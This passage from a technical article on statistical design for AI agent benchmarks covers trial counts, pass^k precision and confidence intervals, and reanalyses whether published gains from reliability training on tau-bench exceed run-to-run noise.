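K = 7.85 × (mean of p_A(1 − p_A) + mean of p_B(1 − p_B)) / (N × Δ²),

where 7.85 is 2.80². Take 115 tasks, the size of τ-bench's shop half, and a mean p(1 − p) of 0.11 for both agents. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 6 trials per task from each agent, 3 points takes 17, and 2 points takes 38.

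A small pilot is enough to estimate the 0.11. If the old agent attempts each of the 115 tasks twice, its two verdicts will differ on about 22% of them, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Half of that is 0.11, give or take 0.02, so the plan may need anywhere from 14 to 20 trials instead of 17. Jarmak advises adding a margin for this uncertainty.

### New tasks set a limit on what repeats can detect

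All these numbers concern gains on the tasks tested. A claim about other tasks of the same kind also has to allow for the effect of a change differing from task to task. Miller includes this in a formula for the number of tasks:

N = 7.85 × (variance of p_A − p_B + mean of p_A(1 − p_A)/K + mean of p_B(1 − p_B)/K) / Δ².

In Miller's first example, the run noise is zero and the variance of p_A − p_B is 1/9, so detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions. But Miller assumes uniformly distributed success probabilities with a correlation of 0.5, which give the variance of 1/12 calculated earlier and reduce the number of questions to 727. In the second example, which has 198 questions, Miller reports that increasing the trials per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With a variance of 1/12, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

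For the plan with 115 tasks, suppose the true effect of a change has a variance of 0.02 across tasks, which is a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. A change that helps by 3 points on average would then still make the agent worse on many tasks. The table gives the smallest average gain that each design can detect with 80% power.

| Trials per task, each agent | Trials in total | On these 115 tasks | On new tasks of this kind |
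|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 12.3 points | 12.8 points |
| 6 | 1,380 | 5.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 17 | 3,910 | 3.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 38 | 8,740 | 2.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | – | 0 points | 3.7 points |

The last entry, 2.80 × √(0.02/115), comes entirely from task-sampling noise, which repeats can't reduce. Going from 17 trials to 38 more than doubles the number of runs but improves the figure for new tasks by only half a point.

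The limit depends heavily on the assumed variance of 0.02. When Liu and Han replaced the model in a coding agent, the excess churn implied a mean squared change of about 0.12. With that variance, the limit on 115 tasks would be 9 points. When they replaced only the scaffold, they found almost no excess churn, which would put the limit close to zero. A team can therefore often show that a modest change to one agent helps on new tasks, but it needs far more tasks to rank two unrelated models.

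### Comparing training methods

For a claim about a method, the training variance τ² joins the run noise, and the unit to count is a complete repetition of the method. Zeng and colleagues use

repetitions per method = 15.7 × (τ² + σ²/R) / Δ²,

where R is the number of times the team tests each resulting agent. They applied it with the median variance on each of their four benchmarks. The three gains are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the published margins they surveyed. The last column assumes that the team tests each agent so often that its run noise disappears.

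| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

On Terminal-Bench, run noise accounts for most of the variance, so repeated testing cuts the requirement from 23 repetitions to 3. On ALFWorld, repeated testing only halves the requirement, because the agents differ more between repetitions. One repetition on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 repetitions use about a billion tokens for each method before any testing. The smallest entries are optimistic because a team with one repetition can't estimate τ.

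The number of runs needed can depend more on what is being claimed than on the size of the gain. If τ is 3 points and σ is 1.5, showing that one finished agent beats another by 3.4 points on the same tasks takes 4 runs of each, while showing the same gain for one method over another takes 16 repetitions of each method, or 13 with unlimited testing.

If the claim covers both the method and new tasks, the variances add:

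variance of the difference = variance of the average effect between tasks / N + 2 × (τ² + σ²/R) / M,

where M is the number of repetitions per method. Suppose two methods each produce 8 agents, every agent makes 6 trials on each of the 115 tasks, τ is 2 points, and the other values stay as in the plan above. Those 11,040 trials can detect a gain of about 5 points.

### Dividing a budget between tasks and trials

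For average success on new tasks, a team that can afford a fixed number of trials should spread them over as many tasks as possible. With B = N × K trials per agent, the variance of the difference is

variance of p_A − p_B / N + (mean of p_A(1 − p_A) + mean of p_B(1 − p_B)) / B.

The first term shrinks only as tasks are added, and the second depends only on the total number of trials. With 690 trials per agent and the values from the plan, the smallest detectable gain is 6.2 points with 115 tasks and 6 trials each, 5.4 with 345 tasks and 2 trials each, and 5.2 with 690 tasks and one trial each. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the standard error for new tasks was 7.3 points, and unlimited further trials would have lowered it only to about 7.1.

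Cutting tasks to save money loses a good deal of information. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays published benchmark results with some of the tasks left out. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of unresolved comparisons fell below the paper's target only once 90% of the tasks were kept. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks were enough to bring that share below 25%, provided that every code repository kept at least one task.

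Repeats are worth more when tasks are scarce. Writing a new task, with its starting files and a dependable check, may take an expert days. If a new task costs c times as much as one trial by each agent, the variance for a given total cost is smallest at

K = √(c × combined run-noise variance / variance of p_A − p_B).

In the plan, the combined run-noise variance is 0.22, which is 11 times the between-task variance of 0.02. The best K is about 3 if a task costs as much as one pair of trials, and about 15 if it costs 20 times as much. If the team can't get more tasks, it can keep adding trials until run noise is well below the variation between tasks. Here the two are equal at 11 trials per task. At 22 trials, the smallest detectable gain is 4.5 points, and any number of further trials could lower that by only 0.8 points.

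Estimating pass^k and finding out which tasks changed both require repeated trials. Detecting a drop in one task's success rate from 0.8 to 0.5 takes 36 trials of each agent. A team that tests all 115 tasks this way at the 5% level should expect about six false alarms if nothing has changed. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the 115 tasks to 5% takes about 87 trials of each agent per task.

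Some tasks need more repeats than others. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 129 of Thinkingbox's 507 tasks, so about three quarters of its repeated trials went to tasks whose verdict never changed. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) presents a method that updates its estimate for each task as results arrive and runs the next trials where they should reduce uncertainty most. The method reached accurate estimates with fewer trials than a fixed schedule. It can also estimate quantities that an average doesn't show, such as the success rate on the hardest task. In one benchmark, it gave a 90% probability that this rate was at least 3%.

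Using early results to decide how many trials to run can bias a simple average, though. Suppose a tester tries each task twice, stops if the verdicts agree and otherwise adds eight trials. For a task with p = 0.8, the average observed pass rate would be 0.88, because two passes end the test with a perfect score, while a mixed pair leads to a more accurate estimate. The remedy, as with regression to the mean, is to use the first two trials only to decide how many more to run, run at least some more on every task, and calculate the pass rate from those new trials alone.

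### How precise is an estimate of pass^k?

The estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k) is right on average, but it can be very noisy. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance on one task:

variance = sum over r from 1 to k of w(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)),

w(r) = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k).

Here w(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen sets of k trials share exactly r trials. Two such sets contain 2k − r different trials, and both succeed only if all of these trials pass.

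When n equals k, there is only one possible set, so the estimate is either 0 or 1. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks for business software, runs every task five times and reports pass^5, so n and k are both 5. The number of runs was chosen partly for cost, after a pilot with ten runs.

For a task with a per-trial success rate of p = 0.9, the true pass^5 is 0.59. The variance of its estimate is 0.242 with 5 trials and 0.107 with 10, when the estimate averages over every possible set of five. Averaging over only two separate groups of five would give a variance of 0.121, so using every possible set gives a more precise estimate from the same ten trials.

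The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how p varies across tasks. The next table assumes 115 tasks and an agent with an average success rate of 60%, whose success probabilities follow the U-shaped distribution from Wang's rule of thumb. Its pass^5 is 34%. The last column shows the smallest difference in pass^5 between two such agents that a team can detect with 80% power on these tasks.

| Trials per task | Standard error, these tasks | Standard error, new tasks | Detectable difference, these tasks |
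|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 points | 4.4 points | 10.5 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 3.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 3.7 points | 4.5 points |

These differences look large compared with those for pass@1, but pass^5 also changes more. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 on a task raises pass@1 by 1 point and pass^5 by 3.4 points.

If a team has spare tasks, adding them can still improve precision on new tasks more than raising n above k. In this example, the standard error for new tasks is 3.1 points with 230 tasks and 5 trials each, compared with 3.9 points with 115 tasks and 10 trials each. But with n = k, the all-or-nothing results can't separate run noise from differences between tasks. An unbiased estimate of the noise in pass^k requires estimating p^(2k), which takes at least 2k trials per task. Ten trials per task is therefore a sensible minimum for pass^5 when the result has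 to hold on the tasks tested.

### Intervals that respect the tasks

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a claim about new tasks, each draw should take whole tasks, as in these steps:

1. Calculate C(c, k)/C(n, k) for each task.
2. Draw N tasks with replacement from the N tested, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Average the estimates over the drawn tasks.
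4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

To compare two agents, the team subtracts one agent's estimate from the other's on each task in step 1 and resamples the differences. It shouldn't also resample the trials within a task, because each task's estimate already contains run noise, and drawing trials with replacement would bring back the upward bias of the shortcut formula.

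Resampling individual trials rather than tasks makes the confidence interval too narrow. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, resamples tasks because its pilot found an intraclass correlation of 0.48. With m trials per task, this correlation multiplies the variance for new tasks by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.48. With five trials per task, the correct interval would be 1.7 times as wide as one that treats trials as independent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports a factor of about 1.5 for its 15 tasks with five trials each.

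The correct intervals can be wide. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tests agents with altered user personas, three times per task. GPT-5.4's success on airline tasks fell by 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 7.2 points to a loss of 27.8. That width implies a standard error of about 9 points, so a test like this would reliably detect only drops of about 25 points or more. Detecting a 10-point drop would take about six times as many tasks. The 25.3-point fall on telecom tasks is much better supported, with an interval from 12.3 to 38.9.

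### Small samples and perfect scores

Even a bootstrap by task is unreliable with few tasks, because it can only resample the observed results. A bootstrap of whole runs has the same problem. With three runs, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest score three times, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The interval therefore extends exactly from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around their true average, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains it only 75% of the time. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats tests of reasoning, found that the typical bootstrap interval was about 5 points wide with three runs, 2 to 3 points with ten and under 2 points with thirty. Such intervals are probably too narrow when they come from only a few runs.

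The ordinary 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has a similar weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

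The ordinary interval fails most clearly at a perfect score. If an agent passes all of 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval goes from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, goes from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely has the same lower end. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the distribution that the interval assumes. In most of their checks with other distributions, the Bayesian interval still did at least as well as the ordinary one.

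The Wilson interval also suits pass^k when n = k, because each task then counts as a single success or failure. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 trials on 231 of 507 Thinkingbox tasks. Even after 10,140 trials, the interval for its pass^20 on new tasks of the same kind is 41% to 50%.

With repeated trials, Bayesian methods need a suitable starting assumption for the whole benchmark. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) assumes separately for each question that every success probability is equally likely. A question with c passes in n trials then has an estimated success probability of (c + 1)/(n + 2). This method ranks models exactly as their average scores do and provides an uncertainty without resampling. On two mathematics competitions, it needed about 44 and 27 trials per question to settle on the ranking from 80 trials, while rankings by pass@k needed 70 and 49. Part of that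 advantage arises because the 80-trial ranking used average accuracy, and pass@k can legitimately order models differently.

The starting assumption matters more for the scores themselves. If an agent passes all five trials on each of 115 tasks, the method estimates its average success at 86%, with an interval from about 83% to 88%. That interval excludes 100%, the true success rate of a perfect agent. The distortion is worse for pass^k. After eight passes in eight trials on a task, the method's assumption gives an expected pass^8 of 0.53, while the U-shaped distribution for an agent at 60% gives 0.76.

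A better approach estimates the distribution of success probabilities from all tasks together. Bowyer and colleagues do this for groups of related questions with a beta distribution, and theirs was the only method tested that gave reliable intervals for grouped data at every sample size. Treating each task as a group of trials extends the model to agents. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, then

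pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1),

so the uncertainty in a and b translates directly into an interval for pass^k. The formula will produce a number for any k, but beyond the number of trials run, that number depends on the assumed shape.

Hariri and colleagues also advise against declaring a winner while two intervals overlap. This rule is safe but requires more trials than necessary. For two agents with equal standard errors and independent trials on fixed tasks, 95% intervals separate only when the gap between scores reaches 3.92 standard errors of one score, while a direct test of the difference needs a gap of only 2.77. To reach 80% power, the overlap rule needs about two thirds more trials than the direct test.

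### Agents that almost never fail

An agent that passes every trial may still have a failure rate above zero. If its success probability is p, the chance of n passes in a row is p^n. A run of n passes rules out a given p at 95% confidence when p^n is 5% or less. For p = 0.99, that takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 trials, which rounds up to 299.

| Success probability to support | Trials needed without a failure |
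|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a failure rate below 3/n. Supporting a 99% success rate takes 299 trials if the plan allows no failures and 473 if it allows one. The tester has to choose a plan in advance, because extending a test after its first failure gives the agent a second chance to qualify.

A pass^k requirement implies a per-trial success rate higher than the stated percentage. A pass^8 of 90% on one task requires a per-trial success probability of 0.9^(1/8), or about 98.7%. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence takes 228 trials without a failure, but an agent with exactly that probability would achieve this only 5% of the time. Supporting a 99% success rate takes 299 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing that test, an agent needs a true success probability of 99.93%,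 which means failing about one thirteenth as often as the 99% standard allows.

The conclusion a team can draw from 299 trials without a failure depends on how it spreads them across tasks. If all 299 are on one task, they support a 99% success rate on that task. If each is on a different, randomly drawn task, they support a 99% average success rate on new tasks of that kind. Three clean trials on each of 100 randomly drawn tasks support a 99% average on those 100 tasks but only about 97% on new ones, because the agent could always fail 3% of tasks of that kind and the draw could have missed them all.

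Comparing two very reliable agents is harder still, because the information comes mostly from failures, which are rare. Showing that an agent's failure rate on one task has fallen from 20% to 10% takes about 200 trials of each version. Showing a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each. When failures are that rare, a team may learn more by testing harder or reworded requests, although the result would then apply to those requests rather than the original ones.

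### A checklist for the design

1. State whether the claim covers the tested tasks, new tasks of the same kind, or a training method, and write down the smallest gain that would change a decision.
2. Run a pilot with at least two trials per task to estimate run noise. For a claim about new tasks, run several trials with both agents to estimate how much the effect varies. For a claim about a method, repeat the training as well.
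3. Calculate the numbers of tasks, trials and trained agents. If the budget can't detect the gain that matters, narrow the claim or save the money.
4. Fix the numbers, the test and the treatment of crashed trials before looking at results. Allow for every comparison: testing all six pairs among four agents takes about 54% more trials than testing one pair, if the chance of any false alarm is to stay at 5%.
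5. For pass^k, plan more than k trials per task, and preferably at least 2k.
6. Keep the model version, temperature, prompts, tools, time limits, hardware, task files and grader the same throughout. If a provider can change a hosted model without notice, record the dates of the trials.
7. Alternate the two agents in time. Run both on the same task close together, in random order, and spread the repeats over several days. If daily conditions shift all scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, testing each agent on a different single day adds 1.4 points of noise to the comparison, which more trials on those days can't remove. Running both agents under the same conditions cancels most of it.
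8. Keep the result of every trial with its task, time and trajectory, so that others can recalculate pass^k or check for broken tasks.
9. Publish an interval for the difference itself and the smallest gain the design could detect.

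## Do published gains from reliability training exceed the noise?

Most papers that compare language models report no uncertainty interval. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, and it covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not papers that train agents. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes that papers on tool-calling agents typically report a single run. It found that scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, shifted by up to about 3 points with the random seed.

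Four papers from 2025 and 2026 allow a closer check. Each describes changing a model's weights to make it better at customer service and reports repeated trials on a version of τ-bench.

### How the four methods work

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 2,000 synthetic conversations, a stage they call cold start. They then used reinforcement learning on τ-bench's own 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The model attempted each task eight times while GPT-4o played the customer, and each attempt earned 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Training then made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in the better attempts.

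*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 shop tasks five times each, and other models judged every action for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools. A smaller model trained on these judgements then acted as a critic, checking Qwen3-32B's actions as it repeated the tasks. The successful attempts became training data for new agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The main baseline, rejection fine-tuning (RFT), also trains on successful attempts but without the critic.

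*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the training tasks to the agent's mistakes. One model searched the failed attempts for patterns, and another wrote new tasks targeting those weaknesses. For example, an agent that kept choosing the wrong version of a product would get more requests involving similar products. The baseline, general RL, used a fixed set of tasks.

In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) rewarded individual steps as well as the final result. Their first version gave credit for looking up data, among other things, and made the agent worse. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so the researchers set that reward to zero.

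### The calculation for 115 shop tasks

Suppose two agents each attempt 115 shop tasks once, and a reader knows only the two scores. The standard error of the difference is largest when both agents pass half the tasks:

√(0.25/115 + 0.25/115) = 0.066, or 6.6 points.

A gain would then have to reach about 13 points to be significant at the 5% level.

CAST's results allow a better estimate. Its percentages for the trained shop agents are consistent with four trials per task. If each task was run four times, the published values of pass^1 to pass^4 determine how many tasks an agent passed zero, one, two, three or four times. The table shows these counts for the 4-billion-parameter model.

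| Agent | 0 passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 106 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| RFT | 62 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| CAST | 69 | 14 | 9 | 4 | 19 | 26.1% | 16.5% |

To compare CAST with RFT on these tasks, only run noise matters. The mean of p(1 − p), which equals pass^1 − pass^2, is 0.065 for CAST and 0.094 for RFT. The standard error of the difference in pass^1 is therefore

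√((0.065 + 0.094) / (115 × 4)) = 1.9 points.

For new shop tasks, the variance of p across tasks also counts. It equals pass^2 − (pass^1)², which is 0.128 for CAST and 0.106 for RFT, so the standard error becomes

√((0.128 + 0.106) / 115 + (0.065 + 0.094) / (115 × 4)) = 4.9 points.

Pairing the results by task would probably shrink this, but the counts don't reveal which tasks each agent passed.

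For a claim about the training method, the variance also includes 2τ², where τ is the standard deviation between repeated training runs. Saeidi and colleagues trained one agent of each size, so nobody can estimate τ from their results. If τ were 2 points, the two standard errors would rise to 3.4 and 5.6 points.

CAST's pass^1 is 1.5 points below RFT's, so there is no sign that it succeeds more often. The paper's case for CAST over RFT depends on pass^4, where CAST leads by 19 tasks to 14. That lead is not significant at the 5% level. Even if CAST's 19 tasks included all 14 of RFT's, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06, and any smaller overlap would give a higher one. With the larger model, CAST leads by 2.4 points in pass^1 and three tasks in pass^4, but neither lead is significant.

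The 18.9-point gain over the original model is more than four times the standard error for new shop tasks, and it would remain significant even if τ were 6 points. It is harder to interpret, though, because the original model did so badly. That model scored 7.2% here, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 24.3% for Qwen3-4B on τ-bench's shop tasks with a different set-up. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning CAST's required response format rather than from learning to serve customers.

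### The other gains

The next table applies the same calculation to the other papers. MUA-RL and Modecrua et al. don't publish pass^2 for these comparisons, so the calculation uses the rule of thumb that the mean of p(1 − p) is half of s(1 − s), where s is the agent's score. For SENTINEL, the calculation assumes three trials per task, the fewest that allow an estimate of pass^3. MUA-RL and SENTINEL take their shop tasks from τ²-bench, which has 114 of them.

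| Comparison | Tasks × trials | Gain in pass^1 | Standard error, these tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST 4B over original model | 115 × 4 | 18.9 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| CAST 4B over RFT | 115 × 4 | −1.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| MUA-RL 32B over cold start | 114 × 4 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| SENTINEL over original model | 114 × 3 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| SENTINEL over general RL | 114 × 3 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
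| Calibrated rewards, 4B, over original | 50 × 4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Calibrated rewards, 30B, over original | 50 × 4 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |

Most of the gains are probably real on the tasks tested. For new tasks, only CAST's gain over the original model is clearly significant when results aren't paired by task. Pairing could change which gains are significant, but none of the papers' main results tables includes results by task or error bars. For example, if the success probabilities of SENTINEL and the original model had a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the standard error for new tasks would fall from 4.4 to 3.3 points, and SENTINEL's 8.5-point gain would be significant.

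The evidence about methods is weaker still, because each results table gives only one trained agent per method and model. SENTINEL's lead of 5.9 points over general RL would be significant on these tasks only if τ were below about 0.7 points, but Verma's own training runs varied by about 5 points between seeds. General RL also lowered a supervised fine-tuned agent's score from 74.3% to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that training on broad tasks can be unstable and lead to repeated tool calls, but one unlucky training run could produce the same numbers.

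MUA-RL comes closest to repeating its method, because it trained models of three sizes. On τ²-bench's shop tasks, reinforcement learning added 18.4, 12.3 and 9.1 points to the cold-start models' scores. The average gain is 13.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 25 if the three sizes are treated as repetitions. This is fair evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning helps, but not that MUA-RL is better than other kinds.

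MUA-RL was trained on the original τ-bench tasks, so its results there don't show whether the gains carry over to new tasks. τ²-bench reuses the retail and airline domains with revised tools, rules and grading, so those domains are only partly new. The telecom domain is a better test, and there the three trained agents beat the original models by 2.7, 3.5 and 3.5 points. The average gain of 3.2 points has a standard error of about 1.2 from run-to-run noise, so a small gain did carry over to those telecom tasks.

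The smallest gain in the table, 2.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model with calibrated rewards, may also come from picking the best of several trained versions. The paper's comparison of reward designs reports one version's score as a range, from 59.1% to 66.7%. The headline score equals the top of that range, and the bottom is 4.7 points below the original model's score. The comparison lists five trained versions, all scored on the same 50 test tasks. If all five were as good as the original, the highest of their scores would still beat the original's by about 2.8 points on average. The original's 63.8% and the trained model's 66.7% also can't come from exactly 200 trials each, because 200 trials would give a multiple of half a point.

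### Fewer failures or failures on fewer tasks

A higher pass^k can mean that an agent fails less often or that its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. CAST shows the second pattern. It failed slightly more trials than RFT (340 of 460, compared with 333), but it had at least one failure on fewer tasks (96, compared with 101). The chance that a success is followed by three more on the same task was 63% for CAST and 44% for RFT. If the difference is real, it helps only shops that can limit the agent to requests it handles reliably.

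Similarly, calibrating the step rewards for the 30-billion-parameter model raised pass^4 from 44%, in an earlier version that rewarded only the final result, to 53%, while pass^1 rose only from 68.0% to 69.5%. On 50 tasks, the pass^4 increase is a net gain of four or five fully solved tasks, which is too few to be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

SENTINEL's pass^3 rose from 43.2% to 51.2%, mostly because its agent succeeded more often. The chance that a success is followed by two more rose only from 65% to 68%, compared with 69% for general RL. Higher pass^k after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater consistency, though *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) interprets it that way.

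Zhao and colleagues didn't report pass^k on their test tasks, but during training they tracked a similar measure, the share of tasks on which all eight attempts succeeded. That share rose, and the share on which all eight failed fell. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports the same two changes for a model that uses tools to solve mathematical problems, with 16 attempts at each. This is good evidence of general improvement on the problems sampled, but it doesn't rule out losses on individual tasks, because both shares can improve while a few tasks go from always passed to always failed.

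In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained agents directly for consistency. They compared pairs of attempts at the same task action by action, using a classifier that detects whether one statement implies or contradicts another. A pair of actions scored 0 if equivalent, 1 if contradictory and 0.5 otherwise, with later disagreements counting for less. A small network learned to predict the total disagreement still to come, and its predictions were used as a reward signal for fine-tuning. Such a reward could in principle entrench failure, since an agent that always fails in the same way is also consistent. But task progress improved in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, so that doesn't seem to have happened.

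The variation in progress between attempts fell in seven of the eight, by up to 30.9% on τ²-bench. Variation here is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it can fall just because the mean rises. If average progress rose from 50% to 60% and the standard deviation stayed the same, the coefficient would fall by 17%. Separate figures for the mean and the standard deviation would show how much steadier the agents became.

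### Losses in other domains

Modecrua and colleagues note that one version with a higher learning rate "breaks some tasks", but the comparison doesn't count them. The clearest losses appear when a paper tests an agent outside the domain it was trained for. CAST trained only on shop tasks, and its 4-billion-parameter model fell from 32.5% to 19.0% on the 50 airline tasks, a drop of more than six standard errors. The original model passed 12 of those tasks on all four trials and the trained model passed only 6, so at least six tasks no longer passed every time. The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 points in pass^1 across all its tests outside the shop domain, which hides the airline loss.

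The airline loss may be partly an artifact of the benchmark. In some airline tasks, the correct outcome is to refuse the request and change nothing. A weak agent that rarely manages to change a booking passes these tasks every time, and may start to fail them once it has learned to change bookings.

MUA-RL's cold-start stage, which fine-tuned models on synthetic conversations, raised the airline score at all three model sizes but lowered the telecom score by 5.5 to 10.1 points. Reinforcement learning then raised the telecom scores above their original levels. A single before-and-after comparison could not have ruled out luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation when three separately trained models show the same pattern.

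### Useful reporting from three runs

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few runs can reveal. The benchmark has 107 planning problems, such as scheduling surgeries or routing vehicles. Most agents completed it only once, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code scaffold completed it three times. For each difficulty level, the paper reports that agent's average pass rate, the standard deviation, the number of tasks it passed at least once, and the number it passed every time.

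Those counts add up to 14 tasks passed three times, 33 passed once or twice, and 60 never passed. Together with the average pass rate of 27.1%, they give a pass^2 of 16.8%, so the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.103 and the run noise is 3.1 points. If the other agents were about as noisy, two single runs of equally good agents would typically differ by about 4 points. The top three agents scored 35.5%, 34.6% and 32.7%, so their order could easily be due to chance. The noise may be somewhat higher than 3.1 points, because the researchers chose the third run for its similarity to the results in their main table.

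In the same paper, Li, Cai and colleagues count both gains and losses when they test whether written advice from experts helps GPT-5.4. With the advice, the agent passed 8 tasks it had failed without it, and failed 12 it had passed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.50. A plain rerun would change about as many verdicts as these 20, since DeepSeek's results imply about 22. They trace several of the changes to specific effects of the advice, but warn that each condition had only one run and that the comparison doesn't establish a cause.

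*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models. To isolate the noise from grading, it also had its language model grader judge the same trajectories three times, which gave 0.95 and 0.79. Three repetitions are too few to compare these numbers closely, but the grader seems to contribute much of the noise. If so, averaging several judgements of each trajectory would reduce it without rerunning the agent.

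### The cost of more runs

Cost is a good reason for training only one agent. SENTINEL's experiments used 64 GPUs, and MUA-RL's reinforcement learning made about 33,000 attempts for each model (eight attempts at each of 165 tasks, repeated 25 times). Ten repetitions would cost ten times as much, and few academic groups could pay for that. Testing is also expensive when tasks are long. ORAgentBench allows an agent 45 minutes per task, so one run can take 80 hours of agent time, and three runs of all fourteen agents could take more than 3,000 hours.

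Saving compute is a weaker reason to run few trials when the agent has already been trained. Four trials on each of MUA-RL's 165 training tasks take 660 attempts, or 2% of the number used in training. Sixteen trials per task would take 8% and halve the run-to-run noise compared with four.

Repeating only CAST's final fine-tuning with several seeds would also measure part of the training variance. That stage ran on four GPUs, so repeating it would take far less compute than repeating the whole method. It would miss the variation that comes from collecting new training data, but it could show whether a lead of five tasks over RFT persists when the seed changes. Publishing the results for each task would take almost no work. With a 115-row file giving the number of passes for CAST and RFT on each shop task, any reader could replace the standard error of 4.9 points with a paired one and count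 the tasks gained and lost.
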